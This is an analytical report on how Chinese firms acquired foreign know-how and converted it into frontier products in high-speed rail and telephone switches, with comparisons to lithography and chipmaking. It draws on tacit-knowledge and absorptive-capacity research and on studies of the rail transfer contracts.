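# China's catch-up in rail, telecoms and semiconductors, and what acquired know-how contributed

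## What acquired know-how is and how it moves

Since the economic reforms of 1978, Chinese firms have learned to make many products that foreign firms made first, and much of that learning started from foreign know-how. Know-how here means the knowledge a producer needs to make something work in practice, whether it is written down or held in people's memory and skills. Chinese firms paid for it, shared factories with its owners, hired people who had it, took products apart to find it, and in some cases stole it. In high-speed rail and telecom equipment, they reached the frontier, which is the best performance achieved by any producer in the world at a given time. They also acquired a great deal of know-how in advanced chipmaking, but as of December 2026 they are still behind, most of all in lithography, the step that prints circuit patterns on a silicon wafer with light.

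Both sets of industries were in China and acquired know-how by broadly the same means, so acquisition alone cannot explain why their results differ. The difference lies in a later step that has happened in one set but not, or not yet, in the other. This report calls that step conversion, which means going from somebody else's know-how to making products that match the frontier in performance, reliability, cost and volume. Public argument about Chinese technology tends to focus on whether the acquisition was fair and how much the firms got. Those questions matter, but they do not explain why only one set of industries has reached parity.

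### Five channels

A licence is a contract under which the owner of a technology lets another firm use it for a fee. It may grant only permission to use a patent, or it may also include full drawings, a supply of key parts and months of training by the owner's engineers. If we know only that a firm held a licence, we can infer little about how much it learned.

In a joint venture, a foreign firm and a local partner own a company together, often a factory. Local staff run the foreign process every day beside people who know it, so they get practice as well as documents. But they may never see the design work, and a partner can become very good at assembling a product without learning why its designers chose its dimensions. Li and Lazonick (2022), in *China's Development Path*, describe how research on this problem in the car industry, where China had offered foreign firms its market in exchange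 for technology, helped to put "indigenous innovation" at the centre of the government's science plan for 2006 to 2020. They define the phrase as improving the quality and lowering the cost of technologies transferred from abroad.

Hiring brings in people along with their skills. In reverse engineering, engineers take a finished product apart, measure it and try to make another. They learn its layout and materials, but much less about the process that made the parts, or about which tolerances matter and which are just habit. *Why China has not Caught up yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2018) argues that this gap has widened in weapons, because they have become so complex that imitation now recovers much less of their performance. Theft mostly yields files (drawings, source code, process recipes) and occasionally a physical sample.

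Real projects combine these routes. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) described a secret laboratory in Shenzhen that recruited engineers from Western firms to reverse-engineer a lithography machine. According to Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025), a summary of the same investigation, the engineers had worked for ASML, the Dutch company that leads the world in lithography, and in Shenzhen they worked under false names and used parts from older ASML machines. The machine came from hiring and reverse engineering together, because the recruits knew what the parts were for.

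Other sources divide the subject differently from the list of five. Li and Lazonick name three main routes by which Chinese firms learned from abroad: joint ventures, experienced people returning from overseas, and global value chains, in which a Chinese firm makes parts or finished goods for a foreign customer and improves by having to meet that customer's standard. They do not include theft, whereas the US government's list, drawn up for a trade investigation, does include espionage. South China Morning Post's *Why the US-China dispute is about so much more* gives the main US allegations as forced technology transfer, discriminatory investment restrictions, predatory acquisitions, cyberattacks and espionage. The two lists cover overlapping decades, and both can be accurate about the routes they describe.

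### Lawful, disputed and proven

Licences are lawful, and so in general are joint ventures and hiring. American and Chinese trade-secret law both allow a firm to take apart a product it has bought honestly, but stealing trade secrets is a crime in both countries. Joint ventures become contentious when the host government makes them a condition of entering the market. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative concluded that China had used ownership limits, joint-venture requirements and administrative reviews to press American firms for technology. Beijing rejected the findings, the South China Morning Post reported, and at the World Trade Organization it challenged the American use of Section 301, the part of US trade law behind the investigation. Hiring can also be contentious, because an engineer who only remembers what worked at the old employer is harder to classify than one who brings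 its files to the new job.

The legal records behind the cases in later sections vary widely in strength as evidence. An indictment or a civil complaint is one side's untested allegation. A settlement ends a dispute without a court deciding who was right. Firms settle to save money or time as well as to avoid losing, though a large payment or a promise to stop using something is at least a hint that the claim had merit. A criminal conviction means that the defendant pleaded guilty or that a court found the charge proved beyond reasonable doubt.

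Even a conviction establishes only that somebody took something, and courts often don't need to decide whether the receiving firm benefited. Court records also give a lopsided picture of how know-how moves, because a theft can leave thousands of pages of filings while a generous job offer leaves almost no record. The best-documented channel may therefore not be the one that moved the most know-how.

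### Why the drawings are not enough

Codified knowledge is knowledge that people can write down and copy. Tacit knowledge is the skill and judgement that people gain by doing the work and cannot fully write down. The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, and the sociologist Harry Collins used a laser as a concrete example of it.

The device was the TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric") laser, a carbon dioxide laser that runs at ordinary air pressure. Higher pressure promised more power, but it also tends to make the electric discharge collapse into an arc instead of exciting the gas evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory prevented this by firing electric pulses, too short for an arc to build up, across the laser's axis. It had a working version early in 1968 but kept it secret until announcing it in 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000,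 and anybody who had built the simpler model once could build another in a few days.

Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, interviewed people at seven British laboratories that had built the TEA laser or were trying to, and later visited five more in North America. The laser suits such a study because it either works or doesn't, which leaves little doubt about whether the know-how has arrived. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that learned to build one did so through visits and telephone calls to a laboratory with a working laser, or through an exchange of staff. Of the twelve transfers he mapped, four involved somebody moving for a long stay. Another British group built what looked to them like an exact copy of a successful laser, but gave up when it failed and they could not work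 out why.

Some of this was ordinary secrecy. Rival laboratories answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing else. But successful builders also did not know which features mattered. One laboratory passed on a set of equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that took this seriously found the job impossible. Another British group filed the electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked well. In a different case, success depended on the inductance of a transformer. Everyone had thought it insignificant until an experienced visitor noticed it, so nobody would have marked it on a drawing.

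Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser. Every laboratory that successfully taught the skill had first made a laser work.

Collins said that his laser case was untypical, since he had chosen a new field and a piece of hardware where tacit knowledge would be easy to see. He did not claim that nobody could ever build the laser from written instructions alone. By the time he wrote, a journal had printed instructions with scale drawings and part numbers, so some of the tacit knowledge was becoming codified. The American laboratory planning to use them telephoned the authors first, and changed the electrode material as a result. A few visits were often enough to learn how to build the laser, but other know-how can be much harder to acquire. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) reports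 that about twenty years passed before anyone outside Russia successfully repeated Russian measurements of how slowly vibrations die away in a sapphire crystal.

The laser study suggests that, among the five channels, a licence with support can transfer more know-how than theft of the same drawings. Two of the North American laboratories sold manufacturers patent rights along with engineers' drawings and continuing consultancy, so the buyers could ask about whatever the drawings left out. A thief with the same drawings would have had nobody to ask, unless the thief could also hire someone who had done the work. This may be why files and people so often move together.

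### What the receiving firm must already know

The visitor could spot the transformer only because of what he already knew. Collins noticed more generally that the number of visits a laboratory needed depended partly on the expertise it already had. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, built a theory of how firms learn on this idea. Absorptive capacity is a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it commercially, and they argued that it depends largely on what the firm already knows. They began with individuals, noting that students who had learned the programming language Pascal then learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP. In their view, firms learn in a similar way. A firm's research produces new knowledge and also improves its ability to use knowledge from outside. Manufacturing experience also improves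 this ability to some extent.

If that is right, two firms can buy the same licence and get very different things from it. The buyer's own earlier research should matter more when the outside knowledge is harder to learn, and hardly matter when anyone can use it without special expertise. A firm can partly make up for missing expertise by hiring, but Cohen and Levinthal thought this of limited use where the knowledge has to fit with the firm's other activities, because new staff take a long time to become effective and need competent colleagues who know the firm's own equipment and routines.

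They also described a trap they called lockout. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field loses the ability to judge what is happening there, so it sees less reason to invest, while the cost of getting back in keeps rising. Eventually it may be unable to use new knowledge from that field, however valuable. In a footnote, they wrote that only firms that aggressively pursue technical opportunities seem to survive in the semiconductor industry.

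Absorptive capacity can help explain a firm's success only if it was visible beforehand, in research spending, trained engineers or years of production in a neighbouring technology. Inferring it from the success itself explains nothing. The theory was also about firms, so it does not apply directly to China as a whole. A country can have excellent engineers in one company and almost none in the company that holds the licence.

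### Three levels of success

The laboratories in the TEA study each needed only one working laser, and it did not have to work every day. One scientist told Collins that the big ones ran perhaps one day in five. An industry needs much more, and "catch-up" can mean at least three things. The first is a working copy, a single machine or chip that does what the foreign one does. The second is reliable volume production, which means making many of them, with few failures, at a cost that customers will pay. In chipmaking this depends largely on yield, the share of chips from a production run that work. The third is keeping up with a moving frontier, which means doing all this while the leader keeps improving, and only this gives a firm lasting parity.

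Lithography in 2026 shows how much the meanings can differ. In July, news came out that China had begun producing its own immersion DUV machines, which print with deep ultraviolet light through a thin layer of water. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) called this mass production in its summary. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) put the number at about five machines for the year, with roughly 20 planned for 2027, compared with the 130 or so that ASML supplies in a typical year. The first machines were due to go to Chinese chipmakers for testing on production lines, not for volume output. An earlier domestic machine, on trial at China's largest contract chipmaker since September 2025, had been compared with a model that ASML released in 2008.

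China has probably built a working copy of an immersion lithography machine, although nobody has shown the new machine in public or released figures for its speed and accuracy. China has not yet caught up in reliable volume production, and it is roughly 15 years behind the frontier.

China lacks even a working copy of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that chipmakers use for the most advanced chips and that only ASML sells. The Shenzhen prototype produces the right kind of light, but as of August 2026 it had not exposed any wafers, according to Tom's Hardware. In October a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled an EUV light source and claimed that 90% of it was Chinese-made. Its output was 15 watts, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026), while ASML's production sources deliver around 600 watts. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at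 Hanyang University in Seoul, told Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, that one could make an equally impressive claim about Esol, a Korean maker of inspection equipment, by saying that it has developed an EUV source and printed a pattern with it. Ahn thought such a statement might be "technically true" and still mean little for commercial chip production.

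The same distinctions also guard against the opposite mistake of treating anything short of the frontier as failure. Tom's Hardware reports that the new immersion machines can print 28-nanometre-class features in one exposure and reach 7 nanometres with repeated exposures. A slower copy of an old design could be very valuable to a chipmaker that may lose access to ASML's machines, or to the engineers who service them. Chinese chipmakers adding capacity must also now buy at least half of their equipment domestically, so the makers of these machines will have customers while the machines are still mediocre, and will gain the production experience they lack by supplying them.

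## High-speed rail: from licensed trains to Chinese designs

Chinese train makers had a guaranteed customer from the start. In the 2000s the Ministry of Railways ran China's trains, planned its new lines and was the only large buyer of main-line rolling stock, so it could decide what foreign firms had to teach and what Chinese factories had to learn. China now has about 70% of the world's high-speed track, and its factories design the trains that run on it, which makes rail a good example of how conversion works. Foreign firms supplied their know-how mainly through paid contracts. People still argue about whether those firms had a real choice, and about how much of the later success came from what they sold.

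### Before the contracts

Fu Zhihuan, railway minister until 2003, begins his history of the programme, *中国高速铁路创新发展的哲学思考* (Fu, 2021), well before any large foreign contract. In the 1980s, he writes, passenger trains averaged 48 km/h and the state budget paid for only a few hundred kilometres of new track a year, so the ministry worked to make existing lines faster. It rebuilt the Guangzhou–Shenzhen line for 160 km/h as a trial, and from 1997 it raised speeds on main lines in six rounds. Chinese factories had by then developed more than 20 models of locomotive and built thousands of them. Their engineers had a test loop in Beijing, opened in 1958, and from 1992 a rig at Southwest Jiaotong University on which a vehicle can run in place at full speed on rollers. Fu says that foreign companies came to China to use such facilities.

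ITIF's *Heading Off Track* treats the same years as a decade of failure. ITIF is a Washington think tank that wants governments to exclude Chinese rail firms from their tenders. The ministry leased a train from the manufacturer ADtranz to learn from it, and local firms then developed prototypes between 1999 and 2001. Only the Blue Arrow went into regular service, and the factories made eight of them. A more ambitious train, the China Star, reached 321.5 km/h in a trial, but its bearings overheated at top speed and it needed repairs more often than the international norm.

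The two accounts differ more in tone than in fact. By 2003 Chinese engineers could build a very fast train, but not yet one that a railway could run all day in large numbers. Even so, Xinmin Weekly (2026) describes the China Star as a bargaining chip that China could use against the foreign makers until the imports wound down in 2006. Those makers would have found it harder to overcharge a buyer that might build the train itself.

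### One buyer and four sellers

Liu Zhijun, who succeeded Fu in 2003, was in a hurry because the existing lines could not carry all the coal and passengers the economy needed to move. A five-year argument over whether to use magnetic levitation or wheels had just ended in favour of wheels. In 2004 his ministry invited bids for about 200 trains. According to ITIF, the winner had to transfer technology to China, and the trains had to carry a Chinese brand.

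The railway ministry typically signed two agreements with a foreign firm at once, one to buy trains and one to transfer technology. It assigned the technology to a factory owned by CSR or CNR, two state groups that have since merged into CRRC. The foreign firm could build the first batch at home while it trained Chinese engineers. It then shipped complete kits of parts for assembly in China, and finally the Chinese factory built the remaining trains with a growing share of local parts.

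Kawasaki and Bombardier worked with CSR's Sifang company in Qingdao, and Alstom worked with CNR's factory in Changchun. The Japanese consortium led by Kawasaki won the largest share of the first round of contracts, around $800 million of the $1.4 billion total. Siemens won nothing in that round and came in later through CNR's factory in Tangshan.

The ministry also kept Chinese factories from negotiating separately with foreign train makers. A factory negotiating alone might have accepted less technology in return for a quick deal. In 2004 the ministry punished the managers of three factories for meeting foreign train makers in secret, and barred two of the factories from building high-speed trains. One of the two had been Alstom's partner, so Alstom had to look for another.

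According to ITIF, executives at Siemens and Kawasaki feared that if they refused a deal with China, a competitor would take it. They also expected Chinese firms to need many years, perhaps decades, to become serious rivals. Some of the sellers sounded content in public, though they had little reason to say anything else about such a large customer. Railway Technology quotes the president of Bombardier China as saying in 2009 that if the Chinese market needed any technology Bombardier had, there was "no need to ask".

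### What the contracts contained

Lin, Qin and Xie (2016), in *International Technology Transfer and Domestic Innovation*, used ministry reports and interviews with engineers to work out what a normal transfer contract contained. There were four parts:

- "joint design", in which the partners adapted an existing foreign train to Chinese conditions
- access to the train's blueprints
- instructions for manufacturing it
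- training for Chinese engineers

According to ITIF, Alstom's contract planned for three complete trains and six in kit form, followed by 51 built in China with 65% local content. Alstom handed over more than 25,000 documents, trained over 500 people and provided hundreds of hours of expert advice every month. It also helped its partner choose and develop Chinese suppliers. The ministry later dropped the kit stage and required Alstom's partner to make four of those six trains in China.

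Lin and colleagues report that under Kawasaki's contract, the ministry ordered 60 trains based on a Japanese Shinkansen model, along with a technology transfer to Sifang worth about 600 million yuan, then somewhat under $100 million. Under other agreements, companies such as Mitsubishi, Hitachi and ABB provided technology for traction motors, braking systems and pantographs (the arms that collect current from the overhead wire).

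The contracts left out the design principles and the data behind them. Lin and colleagues write that Chinese engineers learned how to build the trains but not why they were designed that way. According to Fu, the foreign firms refused to transfer key technology for the bogies (the wheeled frames under each carriage), the control network, the converters that supply the motors, and the air brakes. They provided what a factory needs to make a train that passes inspection, such as production drawings and test methods, but withheld the original design assumptions, the calculation methods, the reasons for choosing key parameters, the experimental data and the control software. Fu says Chinese engineers still needed foreign help for some time to adjust important settings.

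Like the laser builders Collins studied, Chinese factories learned from people who had done the work, but they had much more of this contact in production than in design. Engineers can read the thickness of a bogie frame from a drawing, but not how close the frame is to failing, which matters if they want to run the train 50 km/h faster.

The ministry sent teams to test the factories' engineers and staff on what they had learned. It threatened to stop orders and payments if a factory failed to absorb the technology.

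Buying from four firms kept the ministry from depending on a single supplier, but left it with four incompatible fleets. Fu complains that the trains had different couplers, wheel diameters, electrical controls and seating plans. Railway staff could not easily couple trains of different types or substitute one for another, and they had to stock several sets of spare parts. These problems gave the ministry a practical reason to want a Chinese standard.

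### From the licensed trains to the CR450

The first trains that Chinese factories built under the contracts used foreign designs under new names. The CRH1 design came from Bombardier, the CRH2 from Kawasaki, the CRH3 from Siemens and the CRH5 from Alstom. Chinese firms were producing high-speed trains within three years.

In February 2008 the railway and science ministries agreed to develop technology for running at 350 km/h or more. ITIF counts 25 universities, 11 research institutes and 51 national laboratories and engineering centres in the wider research effort. It also reports that China's national science foundation sponsored 55 high-speed rail projects between 2008 and 2010, 33 of them to absorb imported technology and develop new technology from it. Engineers developed the CRH380 family from the licensed trains, basing the CRH380A on Kawasaki's design and the CRH380B on Siemens's.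 Fu reports that a CRH380 reached 486.1 km/h.

Lin and colleagues call the 350 km/h goal a significant breakthrough over the imported technology, which they say was limited to 250 km/h. That is fair for the Kawasaki and Alstom trains but not for the Siemens one, since Siemens had already designed a 350 km/h version of the same train for Spain. The CRH380 was a real redesign, but it built on strong foreign technology.

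Engineers designed the CR400, better known as Fuxing ("rejuvenation"), by starting from what the train had to do instead of modifying an existing one, a method Fu calls forward design. In Huanqiu's *装上“智慧大脑”,刷新中国速度*, the head of the team that developed the Fuxing's control network says the imported trains' software belonged to foreign platforms and was difficult to change. The team head adds that those trains were expensive to maintain and poorly suited to long runs at sustained high speed through China's very different climates.

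The railway set aside 90 km of a line still under construction between Datong and Taiyuan to test the Fuxing. Two of the trains passed each other, each travelling at 420 km/h. Few train makers could have tested their trains on a new main line, and being able to do so was one of the less obvious benefits of building so much track.

On 5 December 2026 the state railway operator announced that it had finalised the design of its next high-speed train, the CR450. Xinhua's *China completes design finalization of world's fastest high-speed train* (2026) reports that this followed 70 type tests and 600,000 km of operational trials. One prototype reached 453 km/h, and two passed each other at a combined speed of 896 km/h. A CRH380 had already gone faster than 453 km/h, and a specially prepared French train reached 574.8 km/h in 2007, but routinely carrying passengers at 400 km/h would be new. The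 operator says that the train's energy use, cabin noise and braking distance are among the best in the world, but the operator is also the train's customer, and the CR450 has yet to enter commercial service.

China has clearly reached the second of the three levels of catch-up, reliable volume production. Xinhua reported that in 2025 the country had 3,149 standard trainsets for speeds of 300 to 350 km/h and 50,400 km of high-speed line. The technological frontier, meanwhile, was moving slowly. According to ITIF, the N700S that a Japanese operator introduced in 2020 was the first fully remodelled bullet train in 13 years. Its top speed was 300 km/h, and Japan planned to put a 360 km/h successor into service only after 2030. Chinese engineers could therefore spend a decade learning one generation of trains without the leaders moving two generations ahead in the meantime.

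Sales abroad are weaker evidence of parity. ITIF reports that as of 2019 CRRC apparently had no high-speed train that met the European Union's technical standard for interoperability, which firms must meet to bid for European projects. Fu concedes that developed countries have yet to recognise many Chinese high-speed standards. Indonesia's Jakarta–Bandung line uses Chinese standards throughout, but Xinmin Weekly points out that Indonesia had no high-speed standards of its own when the project began. That made acceptance easier to win there than in a country with an established system.

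### Brakes, traction and signalling

According to Alstom's documents, as ITIF describes them, Chinese suppliers first made interior parts for the company's train, then items such as the battery, and finally the traction motor, brakes, gearbox and other complex equipment. In 2010 foreign companies still supplied China with the most sophisticated components, including traction motors and signalling systems, although these made up less than 20% of its high-speed rail market.

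*China's High-Speed Rail*, an opinion article in Yicai Global, estimates that 90% of the supply chain is now Chinese. That share is a poor measure of dependence, because a train cannot run without every essential part, including its brakes. Fu is proud of the Fuxing and credits it with advances in traction, braking and control. But he wrote in 2021 that China still imported a few key products, without saying whether they included brakes, and bought much of its design software abroad.

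Established makers' brakes are hard to replace because a moving train's energy rises with the square of its speed. Stopping from 350 km/h means dissipating about three times as much energy as stopping from 200 km/h, and stopping from 400 km/h means dissipating four times as much. The motors can absorb some of this energy by working as generators, but the friction brakes must still stop the train safely if the electrical system fails. A new supplier has to prove how its brakes perform in rare conditions. Established makers have that evidence from years of testing and service, but production drawings do not include it.

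The worst failure was in signalling. On 23 July 2011, near Wenzhou, a high-speed train ran into the back of a slower one, killing 40 people. The government's inquiry found that lightning had damaged trackside signalling equipment, which then kept showing an occupied track as clear. Chinese engineers had designed the equipment, and the ministry had allowed it into service without adequate checks. Both trains were licensed foreign models, and the inquiry did not blame their designs.

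Railway engineers everywhere know that a damaged signal should show red, so the crash should not be attributed to a lack of secret foreign knowledge. Ensuring that every circuit board and piece of software meets this requirement takes long testing and independent review, and the ministry had been building too fast to do enough of either. ITIF reports that the ministry also ran Alstom's trains at 250 km/h, although the recommended speed was 200 km/h, and skipped recommended maintenance, which led to technical problems. By 2011 Chinese trains were among the fastest in the world, but the country's high-speed rail system was not yet as dependable as the best foreign ones.

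Fu writes that the ministry responded to the crash by putting quality ahead of construction deadlines and matching each line's speed more closely to its purpose. It also put more effort into Chinese designs, which led to the Fuxing.

### The effect on patents

The contracts gave economists an unusual chance to measure the effects of technology transfer, because foreign technology went to particular cities and fields and began to arrive abruptly in 2004. Lin and colleagues sorted Chinese patents filed from 1996 to 2011 by city, year and technology class. They counted all 25 cities where CSR and CNR had their 33 subsidiaries as receiving the technology.

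Simply comparing those cities before and after 2004 would have been misleading, because patenting was rising quickly all over China. The study therefore used a triple difference:

effect = (change in rail-related classes − change in other classes, in receiving cities) − (the same gap, in other cities)

The first subtraction removes the effect of anything that made the receiving cities more inventive in every field, and the second removes any nationwide rise in rail-related patents. The method is valid only if, without the transfer, the gap would have changed by the same amount in both groups of cities.

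The estimated effect was 0.423 on a logarithmic scale, with a standard error of 0.059, which the paper reports as a 42% increase in patents. Excluding patents by CSR and CNR subsidiaries halved the estimate to 0.207. Also excluding the ministry's 1,172 certified suppliers lowered it only slightly further, to 0.201, or about 20%. These percentages are approximate, and an exact conversion would give 53% and 22%. Either way, about half of the effect came from the direct recipients, and firms with no direct part in the rail programme also began to patent more.

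The effect also differed by type of patent. In China, a utility model patent covers a technical solution in a product's shape or structure and usually protects a smaller advance than an invention patent. With all firms included, the effect was larger for utility models (0.384) than for inventions (0.267). Without the direct recipients and suppliers, it was slightly larger for inventions (0.190 against 0.174). The train factories seem to have filed mostly for small adaptations of the technology they had received, as one would expect, since their engineers had the drawings but had not been given the reasons for the design choices.

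Knowledge spilled over to outside firms almost entirely in the 63 Chinese cities where universities had applied for patents in related fields before the transfer. Elsewhere, the train factories patented more, but other firms' patenting hardly increased. This fits the idea of absorptive capacity, since the universities' expertise predated the foreign technology.

The researchers also repeated the analysis 100 times with randomly chosen technology classes in place of the rail-related ones, and found a significant positive effect only three times, so the original result is unlikely to be a statistical accident. The share of the 42% that came from foreign know-how is harder to determine, because the same factories were receiving enormous orders, and from 2008 the science ministry was paying for rail research at universities and laboratories. The orders and research funding would probably have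 increased the factories' patenting even without a foreign partner. Excluding certified suppliers deals with part of this problem for the 20% figure, but the 42% is best read as the effect of the whole programme.

An abstract for a later seminar at the Institute for Economic and Social Research still gives the 42%. The abstract of the published article, *Does foreign technology transfer spur domestic innovation?* (Lin, Qin and Xie, 2021), gives neither percentage and emphasizes nearby firms, which had higher productivity and revenue growth as well as more patents. The 2016 draft found no benefit for cities that were merely closer to a receiving city. The two results are compatible if the spillovers were very local, a possibility raised in the draft. Both versions find that know-how spread mainly between similar technologies, and the published version adds that technological similarity mattered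 more than links between suppliers and customers.

### Who deserves the credit

The dispute over who owned the technology became public as Chinese firms prepared to sell trains abroad. In 2011 Tadaharu Ohashi, a former chairman of Kawasaki, told a Japanese newspaper that the Chinese government had promised to use the technology "only inside China", and that Kawasaki would sue if China violated its rights. Kawasaki did not deny selling the technology, but said the sale was for domestic use. ITIF goes further and calls the exported trains illegal clones. The Chinese side replied that its engineers had gone beyond the foreign designs.

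ITIF found no report of any foreign train maker taking the matter to court. Without a ruling on the licence or the trains, the alleged breach remains one side's account. If the restriction was as Ohashi described, it would plainly cover an exported CRH2. The CRH380A would be harder to judge, because a court would have to decide how much redesign makes licensed technology a new design. If the CR400 is as new as its designers say, Kawasaki would have a much weaker claim on it.

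China did not keep its wish to compete abroad secret for long. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese high speed rail leapfrog development*, the national railway plan's ultimate goal was to create internationally competitive Chinese brands. That ambition would not have cancelled any restrictions in the purchase contracts, if there were any.

ITIF mainly argues that China coerced foreign firms into transferring technology. It says China broke its World Trade Organization commitments by making transfer a condition of entering its market, and that a single state buyer left the firms no real choice. According to figures it cites, foreign companies had about 70% of a Chinese high-speed market worth $6.3 billion in 2002, and 15 to 20% of one worth $23 billion in 2010. Both shares come to roughly $4 billion, so the foreign firms kept their revenue but missed nearly all the growth. ITIF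 also reports a 2010 estimate by foreign executives that about 90% of the high-speed technology in China came from foreign partnerships or equipment. The executives were not neutral, but licensed trains and models closely based on them did make up most of the fleet that year.

Lu Feng, a professor at Peking University, argues the opposite, crediting China's existing engineering base. Fu largely agrees, writing that a country can buy advanced products but almost never the ability to innovate, and that the Chinese rail industry had this ability before the imports and only strengthened it through them. He points to the car industry, where foreign partners also brought technology but the results were different, and says the rail firms avoided merely manufacturing for foreign companies because they were already strong. Fu is not neutral either, since the China Star dates from his time as minister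 and his successor abandoned it. But he acknowledges that the imports brought modern motor drives, tighter quality control and better maintenance. *Technology innovation and entrepreneurial state* (2015) instead gives the leading role to the government, which it describes as an entrepreneur.

The history of the trains supports much of both Lu's case and ITIF's. Chinese engineers had a fast prototype, the China Star, before 2004 but could not make it reliable. The contracts gave them working trains and the methods for building them in volume. Without the contracts, they might eventually have solved the China Star's problems, but it would probably have taken years longer. The contracts cannot explain the CR400 in the same way, because the foreign firms had withheld the design knowledge it required. Chinese engineers had to work that out with their own laboratories, test tracks and universities,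 some of them decades old, and with a ministry that kept ordering trains while they learned.

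## Telephone switches: from joint venture to Chinese makers

In telephone switches, as in rail, a Chinese ministry offered foreign firms orders in return for technology. The train factories that received the foreign designs later led their industry. The main recipient of switch technology was Shanghai Bell, a joint venture, but Huawei and ZTE, two young Chinese companies without a foreign partner, became the industry's leaders. The explanation depends on how know-how spread beyond the joint venture and how much of it the Chinese makers needed.

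A telephone switch is the machine in an exchange that connects one caller's line to another. Older switches did this with moving metal contacts, and the oldest needed an operator to plug in cables. A digital switch turns each voice into a stream of numbers and uses software to route it, so engineers can add features by changing the software. Engineers measure a switch's capacity in lines and in busy-hour call attempts, the number of calls people can try to start in the busiest hour of the day. One early Chinese design, the DS-30, could handle 30,000 lines and 300,000 busy-hour call attempts, according to *Switching systems and switching software development in China* (Chen, Yan and Li, 1993).

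In 1980 China had 0.3 telephones for every 100 people. When the country opened its market in 1978, its network relied on mechanical switches and in places on manual ones, according to Tan's *Telecommunications, Technology and China's Modernization* (2003). Research institutes had worked for decades with little foreign contact and weak links to the factories. Chinese industry could not make digital switches, and the growing economy needed them before industry could learn how. Imports supplied the whole market in 1982 and 89% of it in 1987, according to Tan's figures, which are partly estimates and seem to cover only digital switches.

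### What Shanghai Bell received

The posts ministry, which ran the telephone network, decided to import switches, set up joint ventures and do its own research at the same time. Smith-Gillespie (2001), in *Building China's High-Tech Telecom Equipment Industry*, identifies Shanghai Bell as the first of the joint ventures. Its partners were PTIC, the ministry's industrial arm, and the Bell Telephone Manufacturing Company of Belgium, later part of Alcatel. Shen (1999), in *System-12*, says the central government helped to find the foreign partner and calls the deal a "wholesale" transfer. In 1985 the venture began making System 12, the Belgian firm's digital switch.

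The Belgian firm also brought China the technology for making System 12's large-scale integrated circuits, through another joint venture, Shanghai Belling, with Shanghai Bell as its partner. Smith-Gillespie reports that by 1998, 74% of the switch's components and 90% of its software development were local. By then Shanghai Bell had produced 33 million lines, about a quarter of all the switch capacity sold in China.

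Siemens, NEC, Lucent, Nortel, Fujitsu and Ericsson set up their own ventures. Tan writes that several of them did so because they feared losing their chance to enter the market. Nortel's deal also involved chips. Tech Monitor reported that the Canadian company, then called Northern Telecom, would take 40% of a switch venture in Guangdong and a share in a chip plant in Shanghai.

Engineers outside the factory could also learn from System 12 by installing the exchanges, connecting them to older equipment, loading the software and keeping them running. After a few years of this work, an engineer would have learned how the designers had divided the machine into modules, how it exchanged signals with the rest of the network and which faults came up in service. This was good preparation for designing a switch, but it left out most of the reasons behind the design, much as the rail contracts did.

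### The HJD-04 and its successors

In 1988 the People's Liberation Army's Information Engineering Institute in Zhengzhou began working with PTIC and a telephone factory in Luoyang on a Chinese switch, the HJD-04. Shen (1999), in *HJD-04*, says a military research team started the project. Li and Lazonick attribute its success to the team's earlier work on mainframe computers for the military. Since a digital switch is largely a computer, the engineers could work out what the specialised chips in foreign switches did and achieve the same result with simpler parts. The researchers behind Datang, a state-owned firm with direct government support, had tried to reverse-engineer those chips and failed.

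This is close to a textbook case of absorptive capacity, because the team already had expertise in a related technology when the project started. But *Technology transfer and the acquisition of technological capabilities*, a thesis comparing the HJD-04 with System 12, describes the Chinese switch as combining local expertise with selected imported components.

The HJD-04 appeared in 1991, and the ministry approved it for the public network in September 1993. In 1995, PTIC and the military institute's switching centre founded Great Dragon to sell it. Datang and ZTE obtained network licences for their own large digital switches the same year. ZTE, a spin-off from an aerospace ministry factory, had a digital switch certified in 1990, so the HJD-04 cannot have been its starting point.

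Huawei began in 1987 by importing small office switches from Hong Kong. Its founder, former army officer Ren Zhengfei, decided to develop switches in-house, and his five co-founders left because of the risk. In 1992 the company designed its own chip. China Economic Review's *foreign switch* calls this Huawei's "big break" because the chip improved quality and lowered costs. Huawei received a licence for a small version of its C&C08 digital switch in 1994 and for a large one in 1995. By the end of 1997, 58 wholly Chinese companies were making local switches or related products.

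### How much came from the joint venture

Mu and Lee (2005) give the best-known account of this history in *Knowledge diffusion, market segmentation and technological catch-up*. They argue that know-how spread from Shanghai Bell to the consortium that developed the HJD-04, and from there to Huawei. They also credit government support and a segmented market, which let Chinese makers start at the cheap end. Because their evidence is qualitative, it can establish that a route existed but can't measure how much know-how spread through it, in the way that Lin and colleagues tried to measure the effects of the rail contracts.

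PTIC is the clearest link, since it was a partner in both Shanghai Bell and the HJD-04. The evidence that engineers moved between companies is also good. Li and Lazonick report that many engineers trained at Shanghai Bell went to Huawei and ZTE, and that Lucent's venture in Qingdao lost half its testing engineers to Huawei. But they date the Qingdao losses to the late 1990s, several years after the C&C08, so hiring on that scale probably did more for Huawei's later growth than for its first digital switch.

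Smith-Gillespie, who interviewed managers and staff at Huawei, ZTE and other firms in January 2001, puts much less weight on joint ventures. In this account, the leading Chinese companies mostly built their own development skills, bought good components from foreign suppliers and concentrated on combining them. Managers like to credit their own engineers, so the interviews may overstate the firms' own contribution. But the explanation is plausible for switches, because much of the difference between them is in the software.

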